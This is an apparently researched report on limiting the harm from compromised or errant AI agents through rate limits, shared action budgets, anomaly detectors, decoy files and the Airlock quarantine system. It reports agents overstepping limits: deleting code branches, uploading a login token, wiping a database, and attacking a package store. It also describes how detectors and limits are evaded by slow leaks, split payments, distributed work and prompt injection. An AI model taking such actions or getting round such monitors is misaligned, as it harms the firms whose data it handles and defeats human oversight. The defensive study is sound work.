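Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), proposed slowing the spread of worms from machines they had already infected. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, often to machines it has contacted recently.

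Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a working version:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five machines that the computer has contacted recently. The computer can connect to these as often as it likes.
2. Once the list is full, a connection to any other machine has to wait in a queue.
3. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue and puts that machine on the list in place of the oldest one.
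4. If 100 connections are waiting, the throttle blocks all further ones.

The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm that tried more than 100 connections a second, in a quarter of a second, and only one connection got out. A test worm that tried 20 connections a second added about 19 a second to the queue, so it filled the queue in 5.44 seconds and made five connections in that time. A worm that tried one new machine a second would never fill the queue, so it could contact 3,600 machines in an hour.

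The throttle delays connections instead of refusing them, so a mistake usually delays the user by a second or so. In early trials, users reported no loss of performance. The researchers also ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network through a simulated throttle. Most of it passed without delay, and the throttle flagged none of the legitimate traffic as a worm.

The number of errors depends on what the limit counts. Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) compared several schemes and found that limits based on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, made far fewer errors than limits based on other traffic statistics. People usually connect to a site by name, which requires a DNS lookup, whereas a worm that tries random addresses has no name to look up. A company could use a similar signal for an agent's email, such as whether a recipient appears in the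 company's customer records.

#### Partial deployment and slower growth

A throttle stops a machine from infecting others but doesn't protect it from infection. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 vulnerable machines. Without throttles, it infected them all in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to that time. With throttles on three-quarters, the worm infected only about half the machines in the same time and still hadn't infected all 16 after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, the worm didn't spread at all.

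Moore and colleagues estimated that a throttle on every machine on the internet would slow a worm by up to ten times, but its growth would still be exponential. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected machines grows in proportion to e^(βt), where β is the rate at which each infected machine infects others and t is time. Dividing β by ten makes the outbreak take ten times as long to reach any given size. An outbreak that doubled every 3 minutes would instead double every 30, so someone would still have to stop it.

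Extra time can determine whether a response works. In simulations of a worm like Code-Red, defenders who blocked the addresses of infected machines had to react within 20 minutes to keep the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines in the first day. They had two hours if they instead filtered out the worm's content, because one filter stopped every copy.

The location of the filters also mattered. With a two-hour response, filters at three-quarters of customer networks let the worm infect over 25% of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers. A company's agents likewise send their requests through a few shared services, so a limit in the document service also covers agents that have no limit of their own.

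### Limits for agents

The table gives illustrative limits for the sales agent and a weakness of each.

| What the limit counts | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a tool | 5 edits a minute | One call that changes many items |
| New recipients | 10 new outside addresses a day | A large leak to one address |
| Newly opened folders | 3 a day | Damage in folders already in use |
| Records exported | 200 a day | A slow leak |
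| Money spent | $500 a day | Harm that costs nothing, and purchases nobody authorised |
| Irreversible actions | 2 a day without approval | Many small changes that people can reverse |

Williamson's *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* (2003) describes a forerunner of the cap on new recipients. The throttle limited email because viruses send messages much faster than people do, and to different addresses.

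*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rate limits for short bursts and longer periods, and caps on the size of an agent's output to deter hidden leaks. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, issues permissions that last 600 seconds and allow at most 50 calls to each tool. That averages 5 calls a minute per tool, but an agent with ten tools could make 500 calls in those 600 seconds.

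#### How a token bucket works

Many services allow short bursts by using a token bucket. The bucket holds up to B credits (the "tokens", unrelated to access tokens), and each action uses one. New credits arrive at a steady rate of ρ a minute until the bucket is full, so an agent can take at most B + ρT actions in T minutes.

Suppose the sales agent's bucket holds 20 credits and gains 5 a minute. Starting with a full bucket, the agent can edit at its normal speed of 60 files a minute for about 22 seconds. After that, it has to wait 12 seconds for each edit. A user who asks for changes to a dozen files won't notice the limit, but over 20 minutes the agent can make at most 20 + 5 × 20 = 120 edits.

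Without a limit, the agent could alter 60 files a minute, or 1,200 in those 20 minutes. A plain cap of 5 edits a minute reduces that to 100.

| Containment time | Files altered, no limit | Cap of 5 a minute | Bucket of 20, refilled at 5 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 minutes | 1,200 | 100 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 300 | 320 |
| 7 hours | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The plain cap protects no files if containment takes more than 400 minutes (6 hours 40 minutes). An agent that goes wrong on a Friday evening could alter every file before anyone returns to work.

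Slower damage may also take longer to notice. If containment took four hours instead of 20 minutes, the capped agent could alter 1,200 files, as many as the uncapped agent could in 20 minutes. The virus throttle avoided this problem by cutting the machine off when its queue filled, which was a sign of trouble.

A firm could copy that feature. If an agent attempts 60 edits a minute against a cap of 5, the queue grows by 55 requests a minute. A rule that stops the agent when 100 are waiting would take effect in under two minutes, after about nine edits had gone through. But many agents wait for each reply before making another request, so they would never fill a queue. For those, the firm would need to refuse excess requests and count the refusals.

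#### When the bulk task is legitimate

Suppose the firm renames a product and asks the agent to update 600 proposals. The job takes 10 minutes at full speed but two hours under the cap. If this happens often, someone will probably raise the cap permanently.

OpenAI recommends time-limited grants over standing increases in authority. For the renaming task, a manager could approve a list of the 600 files, one kind of change (replacing the old name with the new one) and a 15-minute window. The document service would save the old versions first, apply the usual cap to all other files and end the exception automatically. If an attacker hijacked the agent during those 15 minutes, the agent could alter at most the 600 listed files and 75 others. Checking that each edit was the approved kind of change would further reduce the damage to the listed files.

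#### Do the services' own limits help?

Google's published limits for its workspace products seem designed to protect its servers more than its customers' files. They allow over a hundred times as many Drive deletions a minute as Docs edits, and a deletion uses less of the Drive quota than a download. This makes sense for managing server load, but it lets an attacker delete many files quickly. The limits apply to each user, so an attacker with several accounts gets a separate quota for each one.

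A company therefore needs its own, lower limits, enforced in the connector or in a gateway that the agent can't bypass.

### One call can delete everything

According to one press report, a single request deleted PocketOS's database. If so, even a cap of one request an hour would not have prevented the deletion. A limit therefore has to account for what each action does.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure agents, gives actions weights from 0 to 1 according to how hard they are to reverse. A company could set an action budget by adding up these weights. The sales agent's cap of 5 edits a minute allows 300 edits an hour, which total 30 points at a weight of 0.10 each.

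| Action | Weight | Most the agent could do with 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that keeps old versions | 0.10 | 300 |
| Delete a file that someone can restore | 0.70 | 42 |
| Send an email | 0.80 | 37 |
| Delete a file permanently | 1.00 | 30 |

The weights alone don't solve the PocketOS problem, because deleting a whole database counts as one permanent deletion. The gateway also has to multiply each action's weight by the number of items affected. Deleting a million records would then use a million points, and the gateway would block it. This requires a count of the items an action will affect before the gateway allows it.

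Reading has a weight of zero in this scheme because it changes nothing, so an agent could copy all 20,000 files without using any of its budget. A company worried about leaks would have to set its own weight for reading or exporting confidential files.

#### Delaying deletion

Another remedy is to accept the request to delete but wait before carrying it out. If the delay is D minutes and the agent requests r deletions a minute, the number of permanent deletions by time T is at most

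r × max(0, T − D)

This is zero with a 24-hour delay and containment in 20 minutes, provided the company also cancels the waiting requests. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay, for example by emptying the trash.

A company may not want to delay every deletion. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) suggests treating an action as lower-risk only if someone can undo all its possible outcomes within a set cost, and asking a person about any other action. Under that test, an agent might be allowed to delete a file that a colleague can restore in a minute but have to ask before deleting a database that would take a week to rebuild.

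Delays can help with email too, since a message held for ten minutes can still be cancelled, but not once an outsider has read it.

### An attacker can stay under the limit

A patient attacker can stay under a rate limit by taking a little at a time. An export limit of 200 files a day would still let the sales agent leak all 20,000 files in 100 days. That is less than the median of 122 days that North Korean workers went undetected.

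Attacks that run up an agent's costs show the same weakness. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool led agents into long, expensive exchanges while still letting them complete their tasks. Per-session caps limited the cost, but the attack still worked on most models and used as much of the allowance as it could.

A limit on the total for a task would stop a slow leak within that task, but the leak can continue if the agent gets a new allowance with every task or every day. A limit over several months is hard to set because ordinary work also adds up. A sales agent that legitimately exports 50 files a day exports 5,000 in 100 days. A limit high enough to allow this would also let an attacker steal 5,000 files at once, unless the company kept the daily limit as well.

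### Fifty agents with fifty allowances

A rate limit on each agent doesn't cap the number of edits all the agents can make together. If 50 agents can edit the same 2,000 files and each is allowed 5 edits a minute, together they could alter every file in eight minutes. One attacker with 50 access tokens could do the same.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents, each with its own rate limit and able to place orders of up to $50,000. The company would risk losing at most $250,000 in total, after recovering what it could from unwanted purchases. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order passed its individual checks, but the company exceeded its risk limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. The individual limits were enough with 10 agents, but with 1,000 the losses reached 48 times the company's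 limit.

Mohammadi then had all the agents share one budget. Before each purchase, the system reserved 52% of the purchase price, which the eventual loss would exceed only one time in 20. It refused any purchase that would take the total over $250,000. None of the 300 runs exceeded the limit, regardless of the number of agents.

Splitting a payment didn't get around the shared budget either. When colluding agents divided a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the individual limits let all of it through. The shared budget let through only $459,000, because 52% of that amount is just under $250,000.

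A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once actual losses reach the limit, did worse. Losses ended 3% over the limit when information arrived instantly, but reached 2.2 times the limit when it arrived late, because the purchases had already gone through.

#### The cost of sharing a limit

The shared budget allowed all the routine purchases made before the price alert but only 14% of the purchases the alert triggered. Later purchases had to wait for a new budget period. Allowing up to 50 approved exceptions in each period let 93% of the later work continue but added $75,000 of risk. Mohammadi charges these exceptions to a separate account so that they don't raise the ordinary limit unnoticed.

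A compromised agent can also use up the budget it shares with other agents. In one test, an uncompromised group of agents completed only 48% of its work. Capping the compromised group at 60% of the budget raised this to 89%.

A firm can combine individual and shared limits in the same way. If each of the 50 document agents is limited to 5 edits a minute, and the whole group to 50, then in 20 minutes one compromised agent can alter at most 100 files and all 50 agents can alter at most 1,000.

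The shared count has to stay accurate when several agents act at once. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overspent on model fees. Eleven entries in its wider catalogue involved sub-agents spending from the same budget at the same time. If two sub-agents both see that $10 remains, each may spend the full $10. In Khan's test of this error, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent when only one agent could update the counter at a time.

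#### What if the prices are wrong?

Mohammadi's budget works only if it reserves enough for each action. The company exceeded its risk limit in 32% of runs when the budget reserved half the correct amount, and in 77% when colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable. Mohammadi's design therefore takes the type of action from the service that carries it out, not from the agent, and reserves the highest plausible amount if the type is unclear.

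An action budget can fail even with correct prices when many actions go wrong for the same reason. In another test, the price alert also cut the average share of money the company could recover from 75% to 25%. The company then exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, even though the budget's records showed everything within bounds.

Prompt injection could have a similar effect. Mohammadi examined published test runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents took the same kind of outside action, so a company can't assume that its agents' losses will be independent.

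These results are better evidence for how limits should work together than for how much damage they prevent. Mohammadi simulated purchases and chose the recovery rates, and Khan measured spending on models. Neither measured how many files or customer records a limit protected in a real workspace, so the reduction from 1,200 files to 100 is still only a calculation.

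## Can anomaly detection catch a compromised agent in time?

A rate limit slows useful and harmful actions alike. Anomaly detection is more selective because it looks for behaviour that is unusual for an account or program, then raises an alarm or stops the activity. Researchers usually report what share of attacks a detector catches, but a company also needs to know how much harm an attack does before the alarm.

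Suppose a detector raises the alarm after the sales agent has damaged n files, and the firm needs t more minutes to stop the agent. At 60 edits a minute, the agent damages n + 60t files in total, up to the 2,000 it can edit. If n is 10 and the alarm stops the agent automatically, the agent damages only those 10 files. If a person takes 10 minutes to stop it, the agent damages 610.

A detector that raises alarms early can still allow large losses if it misses many attacks. Suppose every missed attack results in the loss of all 2,000 files. With a detector that catches 90% of attacks after 10 files, the average loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 209 files per attack. With one that catches 99% after 50 files, the average is about 70, so the slower detector is the better choice.

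### How many files does ransomware encrypt before the alarm?

Ransomware researchers have measured losses before detection for years. *CryptoLock (and Drop It)* (Scaife, Carter and colleagues, 2016) describes CryptoDrop, which monitors changes to a user's documents instead of looking for known malicious programs. It adds points to a program's score if a file changes type, if the new content doesn't resemble the old, or if the program writes data that looks more random than the data it reads. Encryption usually causes all three. Deleting many files also adds points. When the score reaches a threshold, CryptoDrop pauses the program's access to the disk and asks the user whether to let it continue.

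CryptoDrop caught all 492 ransomware samples in the test. The median sample encrypted 10 of the 5,099 files before being caught, and the worst encrypted 33. One family, CTB-Locker, typically encrypted 29 because it began with the smallest files, and the similarity check doesn't work on files under 512 bytes. When the researchers removed those small files and reran one CTB-Locker sample, it encrypted only seven files. Among 30 ordinary programs, the only false alarm was for 7-Zip, whose compressed files look as random as encrypted ones.

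Redemption, a system by Kharraz and Kirda, writes a program's changes to a protected copy and leaves the original file alone until the program appears safe. It caught all 677 ransomware samples after a median of five files, all of which it could recover, with false alarms for 0.8% of harmless programs. In earlier tests, the false alarm rate was 5.9% when Redemption used only changes to file contents, and 0.5% when it also used behaviour such as how quickly a program moved between files. It still flagged encryption and secure-deletion tools, which behave much like ransomware.

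Backups can greatly reduce the damage when an alarm comes late. Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues (2017) report that their system, ShieldFS, detected the WannaCry ransomware only after it had encrypted at least 200 files, but then restored them all. They also report that ShieldFS detected 97% of 1,483 samples, with no files permanently lost. A document service that keeps old versions offers similar protection against an agent's edits, though not against leaks.

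The unit used to measure loss also matters. *Data Aware Defense (DaD)* reports detecting 99.37% of 798 samples, with less than 7 MB lost per program thread in 70% of cases. Seven megabytes could be one presentation or hundreds of short text files.

These results don't carry over directly to agents, because the strongest signals come from encryption. An agent that changes the prices in 2,000 proposals leaves readable documents of the same type, almost identical to the originals. CryptoDrop's three main signals would probably all miss it, although the speed of the edits might still look unusual.

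### What if the attacker spreads out the work?

*The Naked Sun* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2019) showed that ransomware can avoid detection by dividing its work among several programs. Each program handles only some of the files or does only one job, such as reading or writing. In the most sophisticated version, each one imitates the activity of an ordinary program. With 18 cooperating programs, the attack cut one detector's accuracy from 98.6% to zero.

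The attack works because detectors usually score each program separately. The detector RWGuard reduces false alarms by requiring three checks to agree before it declares a program malicious. But the second and third run only if the first finds something suspicious, so an attacker who gets past the first avoids the other two.

Other changes in behaviour also help attackers avoid detection. In *Agentic SABRE* (2026), making ransomware encrypt more cautiously lowered the detection rate from 87.9% to 81.7%. *Evasive Ransomware Attacks Using Low-level Behavioral Adversarial Examples* (2025) altered the behaviour of Conti, a real ransomware program, and reduced a detector's success rate from 98% to 64%.

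Agents often delegate to sub-agents, so they may spread out their work without trying to hide it. Alarms, like rate limits, therefore need shared totals, and a company should add up activity by user, token and destination as well as by agent.

### How do companies detect insiders?

Companies look for malicious insiders with software that compares each employee's activity with their own past behaviour and with that of colleagues in similar jobs. The software builds a baseline, such as an employee's working hours and the number of files they usually open. It then gives new activity an anomaly score, and an analyst investigates whatever scores highest.

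Suppose an employee in finance opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10. A day with 90 files is five standard deviations above average, which looks alarming. If everyone else in finance also opened about twice as many files as usual that day, the likely explanation is the quarterly accounts. Comparing the employee with their peers prevents a false alarm, but it could also hide an employee who waits until the end of the quarter to steal files.

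Researchers often test these systems on the CERT insider dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which contains simulated records of logins, emails, web visits and file use at an invented company. Its malicious employees follow a few scripted scenarios. In one, an employee starts logging in after hours, copies data to a removable drive and uploads it to WikiLeaks.

Good results on synthetic data like this can be misleading. Simulated employees tend to behave more regularly than real ones, so departures from the baseline are easier to spot. If copies of the same scenario appear in both the training and test data, the detector may also recognise that scenario instead of learning what theft looks like in general. Experiments on agents have measured how much such overlap can inflate results.

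### Does an agent have a normal routine?

A baseline is harder to build for an agent whose work changes every day. It might summarise contracts on Monday and reorganise a database on Tuesday, so a baseline broad enough to include both would also include many harmful actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that current agent software lacks the infrastructure to maintain behavioural baselines across sessions.

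Agents with repetitive jobs are easier to monitor. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the usual sequences of tool calls for a particular job, such as directing patients in a clinic, and checks new sessions against them. A company would need to build a separate model of normal behavior for each job.

An agent's task, unlike an employee's, is usually written down, so a monitor can compare the agent's actions with it. If the task is to summarise a customer's history, an email to an outside address is suspicious even if the agent sends such emails every day. This comparison is less useful when the task is vague, such as "tidy up the project", or when an attacker has written it.

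#### Detection from tool calls

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors on records of agents' tool calls. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing files and searching databases. Some detectors represented each session as a graph, linking consecutive calls and calls where data from one appeared in the next. Simpler methods that used only the text of the calls and responses did better.

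| Test | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval, on tasks absent from the training data | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| ATBench, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks | 64.3% | 27.4% |

The text of the calls matters because an attack may use the same tools as the legitimate task. Zavrak scored each detector on how well it separated attacked sessions from normal ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that saw only the tools' names, the length of the responses and a numerical code for the inputs scored 0.64 on new tasks. It scored 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, because it could learn which tools went with which task. A company should therefore ask whether a vendor tested its detector on tasks that were not in its training data.

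Even the result for new tasks may overstate how well the detector works. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing style.

Zavrak's detector also produces its result only after the session ends, so it could help investigators find out what happened, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that depart from their task, penalises late alarms. It also counts an alarm before the first harmful step as false, so a detector can't score well just by flagging every session at the start.

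#### Small leaks can still be serious

Some monitors respond while the agent is running. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, which checks the behaviour of agents on supercomputers against a policy once a second. It detected four types of simulated attack in all 12 trials. The median delay was about half a second because the researchers started each attack midway between two checks.

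Before detection, the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. Even 50 bytes is enough for a password.

#### Checking actions before they run

The safest time to detect a harmful action is before it takes effect. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. The checkpoint would also look for gradual drift from the user's request, whether an attacker or the agent's own reasoning caused it.

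Claude Code's auto mode already works in a similar way, using a classifier to compare the agent's proposed actions with what the user seems to want. Anthropic designed it to catch mistakes like those in its internal incident log. In one incident, an agent deleted branches of code after misreading an instruction, and in another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

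The classifier has two stages, and the second re-examines actions that the first has flagged. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, reproduces Anthropic's results:

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

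The second stage made the system much less disruptive but let more harmful actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate for similar mistakes could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

People may be much worse than a classifier at catching dangerous commands. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers in an Anthropic study caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands researchers had planted, while the classifier caught 89%. The same month, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

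Auto mode did much worse in a separate stress test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 20% of acceptable ones. The test used four maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches, and varied how precise the instructions were and how much an action could affect. Some of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the harmful ones it examined. Auto mode's success therefore seems to depend heavily on the type of task, so a company can't assume that the 83% detection rate will apply to its own agents.

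### Why are most alarms false?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one is compromised. Its detector catches 99% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. On an average day, the detector raises 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones (9,999 × 0.01).

This is the base-rate problem. Von der Assen and colleagues (2025) describe it for ransomware in *GuardFS*: attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector may produce many false alarms. If π is the share of sessions that are compromised, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

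share of alarms that are real = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

In this example, the share is just under 1%. If an analyst spends 10 minutes on each alarm, the company needs about 17 hours of analyst time a day to find one compromised session. Zavrak's better result, a 7.1% false-alarm rate, would mean about 710 false alarms a day. The result on the harder dataset would mean about 2,740, and the detector would still miss the compromised session more than a third of the time.

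A low rate of false blocks per action can also add up to a much higher rate per session. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and errors are independent, a session with 25 harmless actions has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.996²⁵) of at least one false block. False blocks alone could therefore produce a figure like the one in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, which reports that about 10% of one team's sessions included a blocked action and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful.

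#### Combining signals and limiting automatic stops

A company can reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree, or by stopping agents automatically only when they attempt a high-impact action, such as deleting a whole folder or sending files to a new address. The table assumes each detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and that 200 of the 10,000 sessions include a high-impact action.

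| Rule | Chance of catching the compromised session | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99% | 100 |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 98% | 1 |
| Two must agree, but the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 98% | 20 |
| One detector, used only on high-impact actions | 99% if the session attempts one | 2 |

The second row is optimistic, because legitimate work often triggers several signals at once. An agent that prepares a yearly archive may open unfamiliar folders, read thousands of files and create a large export. Requiring detectors to agree also makes evasion easier, since an attacker has to fool only one of them.

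Limiting automatic stops to high-impact actions helps because the detector then classifies far fewer harmless sessions. The company can record the other alarms and look for patterns later. But a compromised agent can still make many small changes, so the rule works best alongside a limit on their total.

### What do volume alarms miss?

Simple signals can catch large thefts. At WorkOS, an employee noticed the surge in queries too late. An automatic alarm on the number of queries could have gone off while the bulk copying was still happening.

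A volume alarm would probably have missed the agent's first access five days earlier. Use of the developers' credential was a better signal at that point, because even a single request made with it on the live tool was suspicious.

A quiet disclosure may produce no such signal. Suppose the sales agent sends 40 emails a day, and a hidden instruction makes it attach a confidential discount list to a reply to an existing customer. The number of emails is normal, the recipient is familiar and the task allows a reply. Detecting the disclosure would require checking the attachment and determining that this customer shouldn't see it.

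Zavrak's results suggest that small changes like this are hard to detect. One detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both a tool's input and its output, but only 37% of those that altered just the input, for example by substituting a different file. An alarm raised after the email is sent also comes too late to protect the list, although it may prevent a second leak.

### Decoy files and canary strings

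A decoy file is a fake document that nobody needs for their work, so any attempt to open or change it is suspicious. *Towards resilient machine learning for ransomware detection* (2018) describes R-Locker, a tool that responds as soon as ransomware opens one of its decoys.

The number of decoys determines how early the alarm is likely to come. If an agent damages N real files in random order and the company has mixed k decoys among them, the average number of real files damaged before it touches a decoy is

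N ÷ (k + 1)

With 2,000 files and 19 decoys, an agent working in random order reaches its first decoy after an average of 100 files, or 100 seconds of editing for the sales agent. With 99 decoys, the average is 20 files. Attackers don't necessarily work in random order, though, and an agent that goes straight to the payroll file may never touch a decoy. In Scaife's tests, some ransomware started in the deepest folders, some at the top, and some with the smallest files, so a company should vary the size and location of its decoys.

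A canary string is distinctive text that a company places in confidential material to reveal copying. If a gateway finds the string in an outgoing message, it can block the message before the material leaves. But an agent that summarises the document may leave the string out, and one that encodes the text can hide it.

A canary can also be a fake password or access key that triggers an alarm when someone tries to use it. False alarms should be rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the fake credential, but by the time the alarm goes off, the attacker has probably copied the file that contained it.

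Decoy files are more likely to cause false alarms when agents share the workspace. An employee can learn to ignore a strange folder, but an agent that summarises or indexes every file will open the decoys as part of its normal work. The company can prevent this by hiding the decoys from the agent's search tool, but a compromised agent that uses the same tool won't find them either.

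## What should be stopped after an alert, and what can be undone?

After an alert, a company can stop the agent that caused it or stop all its agents, and both choices can go wrong. Suppose the sales agent saves a false price list in the shared folder. Stopping the sales agent doesn't affect a colleague's agent that has already read the list and is writing quotations from it. Stopping every agent prevents the quotations but also interrupts work that has nothing to do with prices.

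### A bad schedule in a smart home

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to an alert in a small smart-home service. A planning agent wrote the device schedule once, at the start. An assistant answered questions and sometimes switched a desk lamp on or off. A third agent operated two other devices every five seconds and never read the schedule.

The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule. After the assistant read it, the error stayed in its conversation memory and affected everything it did afterwards. By the time a late alert came, 15 seconds after the assistant started work, 15 of 81 tasks were contaminated and seven wrong lamp commands had run. Another 13 commands could still be prevented, the first of them due 7.6 seconds later.

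| Response to the late alert | Wrong lamp commands after it | Answers using bad data | Commands from the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule came too late because the assistant already had a copy. Emptying the queue of waiting commands would not have helped much either. In a wider count, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert came, and the other 75 would have come from work that had not started.

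In this test, stopping the faulty agent's team worked as well as full quarantine because every affected agent happened to be on that team. In 54 runs of other workflows, where errors often crossed between teams, stopping the team prevented all further harm in only 15 runs, while both versions of Airlock did so in all 54.

When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, simply blocking the schedule worked best, keeping all 45 of the assistant's answers correct. Airlock blocked it in time in only one of five runs, so the assistant averaged nine correct answers. A company should therefore block a faulty file immediately, whatever else it plans to do.

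### How Airlock decides what to stop

Airlock works in four steps, and the first two happen before any alert:

1. Permissions pass down a delegation tree. An agent that starts a sub-agent can give it only permissions that it has itself. Agents hold no credentials for devices or outside services, and have to send every message and action through a control program on their computer.
2. The control programs record what each agent reads, writes and does. Airlock combines these records into a provenance graph, which shows which agent used which item, and when.
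3. After an alert, Airlock starts at the faulty item and follows the graph forward. It marks a task as contaminated if the task used the item after it went bad, then repeats this for whatever that task produced.
4. Airlock stops the contaminated work, using either full quarantine or a minimum cut.

Full quarantine is the default. It pauses every contaminated task, blocks anything the task tries to send, and holds the files and actions it has already produced.

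The minimum cut leaves some contaminated work running but separates it from the actions the company wants to protect. Each possible intervention has a weight, which estimates how much healthy work it would interrupt. Airlock looks for the set with the lowest total weight that closes every route from the contaminated work to a protected action. Suppose email is the only protected action. If pausing the colleague's agent would interrupt five healthy tasks and revoking its permission to email customers would interrupt one, Airlock revokes the permission.

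The researchers had classed lamp commands as protected but not the assistant's replies, so the minimum cut did not stop the assistant from giving the 33 bad answers in the table. An office would have to decide whether a wrong answer to a colleague counts as harm.

#### Acting in time

An intervention is useless if it arrives after the harmful action. Airlock therefore counts one only if

t + β + L < d

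where t is the current time, β is an allowance for planning (0.05 seconds), L is the time a command needs to take effect (normally 0.4 seconds), and d is the earliest time the harmful action could happen. An intervention with these values can stop a quotation that is due to go out in ten seconds but not one due in 0.3 seconds.

The researchers also tried a version that ignored these deadlines. When they added a four-second delay to its commands, a harmful action got through in one of 12 runs. None got through with the deadlines in place.

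New actions can get through while Airlock is still calculating, so it adds wider temporary holds when time is short. It lifts them only after every control program has confirmed its orders and sent its records up to that point. This typically took 0.18 seconds.

### How much healthy work does this save?

The researchers also compared Airlock with the stop controls in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They counted how much of the healthy work at risk each control preserved without redoing it.

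| Control | Runs with no harm after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Zhan and colleagues report that the minimum cut had an advantage of 68 to 96 percentage points over LangGraph. The 68-point figure comes from a comparison with a LangGraph control that let harm through in 12 of 18 runs. Against the other two controls, which let no harm through, the advantage was 82 and 96 points.

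These runs used scripted workers, but a test with real language models gave similar results. Agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a calendar that contained one false booking. In 20 runs without containment, across four commercial and open models, agents took 75 wrong actions after the alert, compared with none when Airlock was used. When the false booking reached the agent in charge of planning, an assistant answered none of six questions under full quarantine and five correctly under the minimum cut.

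The minimum cut is not always worth its extra complexity. In the main tests, it kept only about four points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance, and needed about twice as many control messages. But when contaminated tasks kept starting new ones, the minimum cut kept all of the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

Recording everything slows the agents down. Handing a task to another agent took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 under A2A. Total running time still stayed within 8.5% of A2A's, because the agents spent most of it doing the tasks.

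Scale is a bigger problem. In a stress test with 63 agents, some records reached Airlock almost two minutes late, and it prevented all further harm in only one of 22 runs, though it did report that it could not confirm containment. The researchers put the prototype's limit at roughly ten agents on three computers, so the firm with 50 document agents would far exceed it.

#### What Airlock assumes

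Airlock needs an alert that names the true source of the problem. When researchers gave it only a symptom, such as a bad output later in the workflow, it prevented all further harm in 27 of 36 runs. All nine failures came from a workflow in which the source had also fed other branches.

It also assumes that agents do not try to get around it. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might have attacked the control programs, as they attacked the package store.

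Finally, Airlock works only if every action passes through the control programs. A thief who uses a stolen token directly never appears in the provenance graph, so Airlock would have had no effect on the Drift thefts.

The graph can also overestimate how far contamination spread, because it records what an agent read but not whether the text influenced it. In a trial with three coding agents, three pieces of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 messages on a shared board as contaminated.

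### Why deleting an agent may not end its access

Deleting an agent removes its software, but a service may keep accepting the agent's token until the token expires or someone revokes it at the service. The agent may also have used the token to obtain other tokens or schedule work.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list what each common step can leave behind.

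| Step | What may still be able to act |
|---|---|
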